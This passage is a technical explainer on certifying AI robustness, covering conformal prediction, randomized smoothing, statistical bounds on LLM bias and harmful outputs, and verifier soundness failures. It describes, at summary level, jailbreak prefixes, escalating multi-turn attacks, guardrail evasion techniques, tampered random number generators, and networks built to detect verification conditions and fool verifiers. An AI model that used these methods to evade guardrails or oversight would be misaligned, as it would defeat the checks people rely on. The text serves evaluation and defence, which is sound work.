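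Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + ε/σ)

RSCP raises the threshold to allow for the attack. With ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.91. If the true label was in the ordinary set before the attack, it is still in the enlarged set afterwards, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise. Gendler and colleagues estimated it from a finite sample but left out the estimation error. Yan and colleagues point out that this makes the guarantee invalid in practice. Adding an error bound for every calibration image is difficult because the threshold depends on all of the images, so all the bounds must hold at once. With 10,000 images and 99.9 percent confidence for each, Yan and colleagues put the joint confidence at 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045 percent.

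Their solution, RSCP+, uses the sample average itself as the score. The counting argument allows random scores, as long as the program computes them in the same way for the calibration images and the new one. The sampling error then matters in only two places, the new image's score without the attack and its score with it. By Hoeffding's inequality, each estimate is off in the harmful direction by more than

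b = √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

with probability at most β, where N is the number of noisy copies.

Suppose a buyer permits 10 percent miscoverage and the tester sets β to 0.1 percent. If the tester calibrates for 90 percent coverage, the true label can be missing because its score was too high even without an attack (10 percent) or because one of the two estimates was off (0.1 percent each). These add up to 10.2 percent, so the guaranteed coverage is only 89.8 percent. Yan and colleagues therefore calibrate for 90.2 percent, which reduces the total to 9.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 10 percent. With 1,000 calibration images, this means using the 903rd lowest score instead of the 901st.

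That change is tiny, but the margin b can be large enough to make the set useless. With 256 noisy copies, b is 0.116. In the example above, the first margin raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.916, the allowance for the attack raises it to 0.970, and the second margin raises it to 1.086. No score can exceed 1, so the set contains every label. The same thing happened in Yan and colleagues' experiments with the original scores, where the average set contained all 10 labels on CIFAR-10 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

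Transforming the scores before smoothing produced useful sets. The transformation pushes most scores towards 0 or 1, so few labels lie just above the threshold and enter the set when the threshold rises. On ImageNet, with ε = 0.25 and a tighter inequality than Hoeffding's, the average set shrank to 59 labels, a large reduction but still too many labels for most decisions. The results for CIFAR-10 were much better, and improved with more noisy copies.

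| Noisy copies per image | Margin b | Average set size on CIFAR-10 (10 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.116 | 2.29 |
| 512 | 0.082 | 2.09 |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 1.95 |
| 2,048 | 0.041 | 1.87 |
| 4,096 | 0.029 | 1.82 |

### One certificate, or one noisy copy

Newer methods need less computing. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) records only whether each noisy copy's score passes a cut-off. The most an attack can change the share of copies that pass depends only on that share, so one calculation works for every image. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) bounded the worst-case score under attack, using Gaussian noise or, for binary data, noise that flips entries.

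*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) runs the network on only one noisy copy of each image and bounds the coverage instead of the scores. For a given image, the prediction set contains the true label for some share of the possible noise draws, and the smoothing theorem limits how far an attack can reduce this share. The worst-case formula is convex, so the limit also holds for the average over images. If the perturbation is half as long as σ, guaranteeing 90 percent coverage under attack requires sets large enough to be calibrated for 96.3 percent coverage on noisy images.

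With a single copy, the guarantee is also weaker because it holds only on average over the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the coverage. Earlier methods ensured that if an image's set included the true label before the attack, it would still include it afterward.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a deterministic verifier instead of noise to bound the scores. This works for any norm the verifier supports, but only for networks it can handle. The paper contrasts its guarantee with an earlier one by Ghosh and colleagues, which covers only a share of perturbations drawn from a specific distribution. A supplier who advertises "robust coverage" could mean either guarantee.

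### Drawing prompts at random

For large language models, testers usually certify a population of prompts. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) estimate that there are about 10^10,000 possible prompts of up to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They reason that there will always be some prompts that produce a biased answer, so a certificate should state how often biased answers occur.

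The method starts with prompts that differ only in a demographic detail, for example a man or a woman in the same profession. It draws a random prefix, puts it in front of each prompt, and has an automatic detector compare the model's answers. After 50 draws, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of unbiased answers. Some prefixes are random tokens, and others are built from jailbreaks, which are texts that people write to get around a model's safety training. To build these, the method inserts instructions from several jailbreaks into a main one and occasionally swaps a token.

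The table shows results for some models of 2023 and 2024. Each interval is an average over 250 sets of prompts about professions.

| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Interval with random tokens | Interval with mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
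| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

Mistral 7B appears unbiased without a prefix and does worst with mixed jailbreaks, so a rate can only be interpreted alongside the distribution of prompts it was measured on. Even 50 unbiased results out of 50 give an interval of 93 to 100 percent, so this test can't show that a model is biased less than 7 percent of the time. The interval applies to what the detector flags, which matched human judgement in 76 percent of cases. The detector counts a refusal to answer as unbiased.

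*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to whole conversations, with questions drawn from a network of related questions. In one version, the next question is closer to a harmful goal when the model complies and farther from it when the model refuses. For the worst model, the certified lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic answer was as high as 70 percent.

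*Lumos* (2025) is a programming language for writing such tests. One example certifies Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model that reads images and text, on simulated driving scenes. The model must say whether a right turn is possible when the road is clear. From 200 scenes, the 95 percent interval for the rate of correct answers was 78 to 88 percent in clear weather and 3 to 10 percent in heavy rain. A single figure for all weather would depend mostly on how often it rains in the simulation. The draws must also be independent, so a model that judges the answers must start afresh each time and stay the same throughout the test.

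### One prompt, many answers

Language models usually choose each token at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When each model answered once, choosing the most likely token at every step, only a small share of the requests led to harmful output. As the number of randomly sampled answers per request increased to 10,000, the number of requests with at least one harmful answer kept rising for every model. A certificate based on one answer per prompt can still be correct for a random prompt with a random answer, but it doesn't cover a user who asks the same thing repeatedly.

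*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the risk for one fixed prompt. In its example, a model gave no harmful answers at a moderate level of randomness and four harmful answers at a higher level. With no harmful answers, the lower bound on the probability of harm is zero, but the upper bound is still above zero, so the result doesn't prove safety.

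They also found a way to get a lower bound above zero when harm is too rare to sample. Multiplying the model's token probabilities gives the exact probability of any particular answer. Their program steers the model towards harmful answers, then adds up how likely these would have been without the steering. If it finds two harmful answers, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 percent, the total risk is at least 0.03 percent. This bound needs no confidence level, but it can't show that a model is safe, since the search may have missed other harmful answers.

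*BEAVER* (2025) computes deterministic bounds on the risk for each prompt and draws the prompts at random, so the confidence level applies only to the choice of prompts. Using 300 prompts per task, it found with 95 percent confidence that, for each of five models, at least 42 percent of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test were risky.

### When some prompt always gets through

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concludes that for any finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters that block forbidden requests), some prompt gets past them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced the proof in June 2026 and presents it as support for continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026). A low failure rate may seem to conflict with this result.

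The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. If a checker could prove it for one of them, a program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then output the prompt x it refers to. This program needs little more than the number n written in binary, so for large n it is much shorter than n. But it outputs x, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore can't prove any of these true statements once n is large enough. A second theorem gives a version for prompts of limited length.

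The conclusion about guardrails doesn't follow from this result. The unprovable statements are about how short a program that writes x can be, while a guardrail only has to recognize that x is forbidden. The search in the proof even goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes that a program can already recognize them. A filter that blocks every prompt would also stop the forbidden ones, though it would be useless.

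Experience with attacks still makes the conclusion plausible for useful systems. Vassilev lists many ways to disguise a request, including poetry, role play, pictures made of text characters and gradually escalating conversations, and cites recent attacks on AI agents with success rates close to 100 percent.

Even if such a prompt always exists, a low measured failure rate can be correct. Suppose a tester draws 92,099 prompts at random from ordinary use and none gets past the guardrails, which again supports a failure rate of at most 0.01 percent with 99.99 percent confidence. Suppose also that one sentence defeats the guardrails every time but accounts for only one in a trillion ordinary prompts. The chance that the tester drew it is about one in 11 million. The tester's figure is correct for ordinary use, even though an attacker who knows the sentence succeeds on every attempt.

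The proof doesn't show attackers how to find the sentence. Vassilev recommends that defenders keep searching for such prompts and updating their guardrails until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources" (quoted in Help Net Security, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*). Exploits are easy to find when the measured failure rate is high. If at least 70 percent of randomly drawn conversations produce a catastrophic answer, an attacker who draws conversations the same way needs fewer than 1.5 on average to get one. But a low rate doesn't establish that exploits are hard to find, because an attacker doesn't have to search at random.

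## What can make a certificate fail that its confidence level does not count?

A certificate's confidence level counts only one kind of failure, an unlucky sample of noise. It leaves out errors in the calculation, such as rounding, faulty random numbers and bugs. It also leaves out certificates that are true but cover less than readers assume.

### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. A program that keeps seven digits rounds 0.8 + 0.01234567 to 0.8123457. Subtracting 0.8 then gives 0.0123457 instead of 0.01234567.

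Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, used rounding error to produce a false certificate. Their base classifier takes a single number x and returns class 1 if the computer evaluates (x − a) + a as equal to x, where a is 210/255. In exact arithmetic the two are always equal. With rounding, they are equal for practically every noisy copy of a, but for only 46 percent of the noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, smoothing certifies class 1 within 1.26 of a, or within 1.9 if the Clopper-Pearson bound replaces their simpler one. Yet the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at the input 0, which is 0.82 from a. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the vote count was accurate.

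The smoothing theorem fails here because it relies on nearby inputs having noisy copies in common. Rounding makes some results impossible to reach from a given starting value, whatever noise the computer adds, and this effect compounds over an image's thousands of pixel values. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein could choose a second image, at most two brightness steps away in any value, such that a noisy copy of the first had at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible copy of the second. Votes at one image therefore carry almost no information about the other.

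Voráček and Hein also constructed a classifier that correctly sorts each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images into one of two classes and receives a certificate of radius 3 for each, at the usual α of 0.001. Yet each of these images has an adversarial example within distance 1. They compare the danger to the diesel scandal, in which car makers' software detected emissions tests. A company that knew the test images could get excellent certificates for a network that is ordinary on all other images.

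This risk is avoidable with little extra computation. Voráček and Hein round each noisy pixel value to the nearest brightness step and treat the rounding as part of the base classifier, which the theorem allows. This leaves only finitely many possible noisy values, so the program can calculate their probabilities to high precision and sample the values directly using random integers. The chance that any value in 100,000 copies of an ImageNet photograph is drawn wrongly is below 0.0004 percent. In the one-number example, the certified radius shrinks to 0.6, which is correct.

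This method took 9.87 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image, and the standard one took 9.82. On an ordinary network with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.0 percent with this method and 60.2 percent with the standard one, a difference of one image in 500. So the networks people certify in practice don't seem to have the problem, though Voráček and Hein note that failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove there isn't one.

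The speed depends on reusing the same noise for every image. With fresh noise, the time rises to 31.7 seconds. Reuse leaves each certificate's failure probability unchanged, but false certificates may occur in clusters. The Bonferroni correction still works, but the formula that lowered Cohen and colleagues' 49 percent to a guaranteed 48.0 percent no longer applies, because it assumes that errors on different images are independent.

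### Rounding in exact certificates

A linear classifier has an exact certificate, because the distance from an input to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples inside radii that a computer had calculated this way. They moved each input towards the boundary by the certified distance, then tried many neighbouring floating-point values. On random linear classifiers with enough inputs, they succeeded about half the time, which makes sense if rounding is as likely to raise a radius as to lower it.

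The overshoot is usually tiny. One handwritten digit had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, and a perturbation of length 333.6087764918924 changed its label. The attacks succeed partly because of rounding in the measured length of the perturbation. When Jin and colleagues required the true length to lie within the radius, the success rate on random classifiers fell to about 5 percent. For linear classifiers trained on handwritten digits, the highest rate fell from 23.24 to 0.16 percent.

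Jin and colleagues tested neural networks only under the looser rule. β-CROWN, a verifier descended from CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images (2.6 percent) on a tiny network. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming, which uses a general optimization program, wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 (15.83 percent) on a more ordinary network. These rates are high because the verifiers were run at the exact distance at which the researchers' attack had just succeeded. A buyer who fixes a radius of 0.5 beforehand gets a false certificate of this kind only if the nearest error lies in the same tiny gap.

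Rounding error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers, and in one artificial example it reached about 1,000, so subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't reliable. Interval arithmetic is safer. The program stores every number as a lower and an upper limit, rounds the limits outwards at each step, and reports the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero.

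Jin and colleagues also report success rates of up to 21.11 percent against randomized smoothing, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result. They point out that the attack tried many perturbations and counted any that lost a majority vote as a success, so some would succeed by chance. The published numbers support this explanation. With σ = 7, the success rate fell from 21.11 percent with 100 noisy copies to 4.79 percent with 10,000. More copies allow larger certified radii, which should have made a genuine rounding attack easier.

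### When the noise isn't random enough

Every confidence calculation so far assumes independent noise from a known distribution. Computers normally produce this noise with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that computes a long, random-looking sequence from a short starting value.

The stated 99.9 percent confidence does not account for errors in generating the random noise. If a faulty generator repeats the same 1,000 noise patterns 100 times each, and the network gives every noisy copy of the input the same label, CERTIFY, the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues, counts 100,000 votes and returns a radius of 3.81σ. The 1,000 distinct copies support a radius of only 2.46σ. If the noise's standard deviation is instead 10 percent smaller than the σ used in the calculation, every radius is about 11 percent too large.

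An attacker could cause such errors on purpose. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes two attacks on randomized smoothing in which someone uses their influence over the random number generator to replace the noise distribution. The altered generator still passed the official test suite of NIST, the US standards institute, at the suite's default settings. So passing a general randomness test doesn't validate the noise behind a certificate. The sound version of smoothing doesn't solve this, because it still needs the equivalent of a fair coin.

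### Is a deterministic certificate worth 100 percent?

A deterministic proof has no α, but the program that produces it can still be wrong. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, so even the order of additions can change the result. In an 8-bit format that Voráček and Hein use as an illustration, 2.375 + 3.75 + 3.25 gives 9 if the computer adds the first two numbers first and 9.5 if it starts with the last two.

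In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that common methods for bounding a network's exact output, including interval analysis, don't guarantee bounds on what the deployed computer will return. They also built networks that detect features of the computing environment, such as the precision and order of operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. These networks were built to deceive, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary ones, but it does mean that a buyer who distrusts the supplier can't rely on the proof alone.

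Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that a certificate can fail without deception. According to Jin and colleagues, Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of a test image, then found an adversarial example that violated the adjusted image's certificate. Jin and colleagues later found a violation without adjusting the original image first.

Smoothing has the advantage that its theorem allows any base classifier, so rounding inside the network does not invalidate the certificate as long as the network behaves the same way when certified and when used.

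### What soundness benchmarks found

A wrong proof is hard to notice because only a counterexample would expose it, and the verifier has just reported that none exists. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with 26 networks trained to misclassify 206 chosen inputs that the usual attacks fail to find. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of this benchmark in which every problem had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably meant a bug. Another benchmark, in the 2026 competition, turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks.

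The table gives a selection of the 2026 main-track results of Ladner and colleagues, which show how much verifiers differ. Not all the errors are false proofs, because some are counterexamples that a tool claimed to have found but failed to supply.

| Tool | Place | Correct answers | Recorded errors | Errors as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 0 | 0% |
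| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 0 | 0% |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 | 79% |

Agate's developer calls it an early implementation. Vibecheck, which made no recorded errors, is "vibe-coded", meaning that someone wrote it by prompting an AI model. The top tools' results are impressive, but the tools could still have made undetected mistakes. On problems without a known answer, a false proof counts as an error only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The organizers also don't penalize a proof if the counterexample works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in the network's output, because rounding could explain the disagreement. So the competition is good at catching bugs but mostly misses the tiny overestimates that Jin and colleagues exploited.

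The organizers eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. A buyer would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

### Networks with a built-in limit

The limit L on how fast a network's scores can change is called a Lipschitz constant, and it is used to convert the top class's lead into a certified radius. It is hard to obtain an L that is both valid and small. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but Voráček and Hein put this product between 10^30 and 10^130 for the deep networks common in smoothing.

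Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore limit each layer's Lipschitz constant during design or training. A common choice is an orthogonal layer, which rotates or reflects its input without changing any distances. Its constant is exactly 1, and so is the bound for any stack of such layers. Encouraging a low constant in training isn't enough for a certificate. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses this approach and states that the radius calculated from its target constant isn't certified. Attention, the central component of the transformers behind language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

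These certificates can also fail because of flaws in the program that issues them. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and others, who found such flaws in a published program while building a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness. In one demonstration, the published program certified a network as robust on 98.42 percent of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although an attack within that radius could fool the network on an even larger share of them.

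A subtler error comes from the power method, a standard way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. If it underestimates the constant of each of 20 layers by 1 percent, the radius is 22 percent too large. Methods that approach the true value from above avoid this error.

Voráček and Hein expect rounding errors in Lipschitz-bounded networks to stay very small, since such networks barely amplify them. But *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples even for certifiers with machine-checked proofs. These are possible because the proofs assume exact arithmetic. The discrepancies are most pronounced in 16-bit formats, but networks built to produce them also show meaningful discrepancies in 32-bit arithmetic. LipNeXt, the Lipschitz-bounded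 design with up to billions of parameters, trains with reduced precision. Brau and colleagues point out that its guarantee therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole process.

EigenOrbit and dermatologists in Trieste adapted a Lipschitz-bounded ImageNet network to diagnose hair loss from close-up images of 143 patients, according to an announcement in Business News This Week. The layers they added are orthogonal for all parameter values, so adapting the network does not change its Lipschitz bound.

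| Method of adapting the network | Accuracy | Correct and certified at radius 36/255 | Correct and certified at radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal adapter | 80.4% | 63.8% | 20.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.5% | 35.6% | 0% |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 71.5% | 31.6% | 0% |

No attack succeeded within a certified radius. These percentages are for images. Patient-level validation has not yet been done, so performance on new patients could differ.

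### A guarantee of the wrong answer

The adapted network misdiagnoses 19.6 percent of the test images, and some of those wrong diagnoses may still be certified as robust. A program could certify correctness only if it had the right answer for each new image, and Brau and colleagues say that no current approach comes close to this.

Certified accuracy excludes certificates for wrong predictions, so they don't inflate the result on a test set. But someone looking at the certificate for a single image needs to know what share of certificates belong to wrong predictions, which papers seldom report. If 49 percent of images were classified correctly and certified, and another 5 percent were misclassified and certified, about 9 percent of all certificates would belong to wrong predictions. Anyone with labelled images can measure this share.

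### Changes outside the norm ball

The hair-loss announcement mentions slight rotation, a second photograph of the same area and recompression as reasons for wanting certified robustness, but its certificates are unlikely to cover them. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows a change of one brightness step in at most 1,296 pixel values. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing them all by one step produces a perturbation almost 11 times as long as the radius.

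Rotation is worse, since turning such an image by one degree moves the pixels at the middle of each edge by about two positions. If only 100 values along the rim of a stop sign change by 100 steps each, the perturbation has length 3.9. That is about seven times the radius of 0.57 that CERTIFY gives for 99,000 votes at σ = 0.25.

Deterministic verifiers can certify camera movements directly, but so far only tiny ones. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers shifts on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of about 0.00025 degrees. It records the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, and the verifier must check every combination of values within those ranges, including many images that no camera position could produce. Random testing handles much larger changes, such as the 35-degree rotations in PRoA's experiments, but its guarantee covers only a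 share of the rotations.

### A large certificate for the attacker's image

An attacker can also create a misclassified image that has a valid certificate. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein demonstrated this in 2020 in *Breaking certified defenses*. The attacker changes an image by more than the certified radius, in a way that people overlook, until it lies well inside the region of a wrong class. The altered image then gets a certificate with a large radius. That certificate is true, since small changes to the altered image don't affect its predicted label, and so is the original image's certificate.

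The only constraint is that two certified balls with different labels can't overlap. If the stop-sign photograph and the attacker's version both have a radius of 0.57, they must be at least 1.14 apart. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, that distance is less than one brightness step per value. The certificates don't rule out such a version, though this doesn't prove that one exists for every photograph. A system that treats a large radius as a sign of an untampered image is therefore easy to mislead.

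### Certifying one system and using another

A certificate also no longer applies if the installed system differs from the one the tester certified. For smoothing, the most obvious mistake is to install the base classifier without the vote, but smaller differences matter too. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) considers a system that discards nine out of ten noisy copies, perhaps because they look unrealistic. If 90 percent of the remaining copies get the label "stop sign", the usual formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But the proof applies to the share of all noisy copies that were both kept and labelled "stop sign", which is only 9 percent, far too low for a certificate.

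Engineers often convert a finished network to lower-precision numbers so that it runs faster. Jin and colleagues cite earlier findings that a proof for the floating-point version may not hold for the converted one.

### Which of these risks exceed 0.1 percent?

Wrong predictions are usually by far the largest risk. The smoothed ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues mislabeled about 30 percent of images at σ = 0.25, which is 300 times an α of 0.1 percent.

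| Failure | Size compared with an α of 0.1 percent | Can a buyer measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | Usually far larger | Yes, with labelled images |
| Change outside the ball | Depends on how often it occurs; easily larger | Yes, for a specified change such as rotation |
| Verifier bug | From smaller to much larger, depending on the tool | Partly, with problems whose answers are known |
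| Rounding | Probably smaller for ordinary networks; certain if someone exploits it | Hard to measure, but sound arithmetic can prevent it |
| Tampered random numbers | Unknown | Not reliably with standard tests |
| Crafted image with a large certificate | Depends on the attacker | No |

Errors in the calculation limit how much a smaller α helps. If a program has a 0.1 percent chance of a bug that affects a given certificate, reducing α from 0.1 percent to 0.0001 percent lowers the bound on the total risk only from 0.2 percent to about 0.1 percent.

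The best verifiers may have a lower error rate than that, but there isn't yet enough evidence to show it. One error in 3,165 answers is a rate of 0.03 percent, which is below an α of 0.1 percent but above an α of 0.01 percent. Even if the competition's problems were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 0.15 percent at 95 percent confidence. If a verifier made no mistakes on the 206 hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench, we could conclude only that its error rate on such problems is at most 1.4 percent, under the same assumption and at the same confidence.
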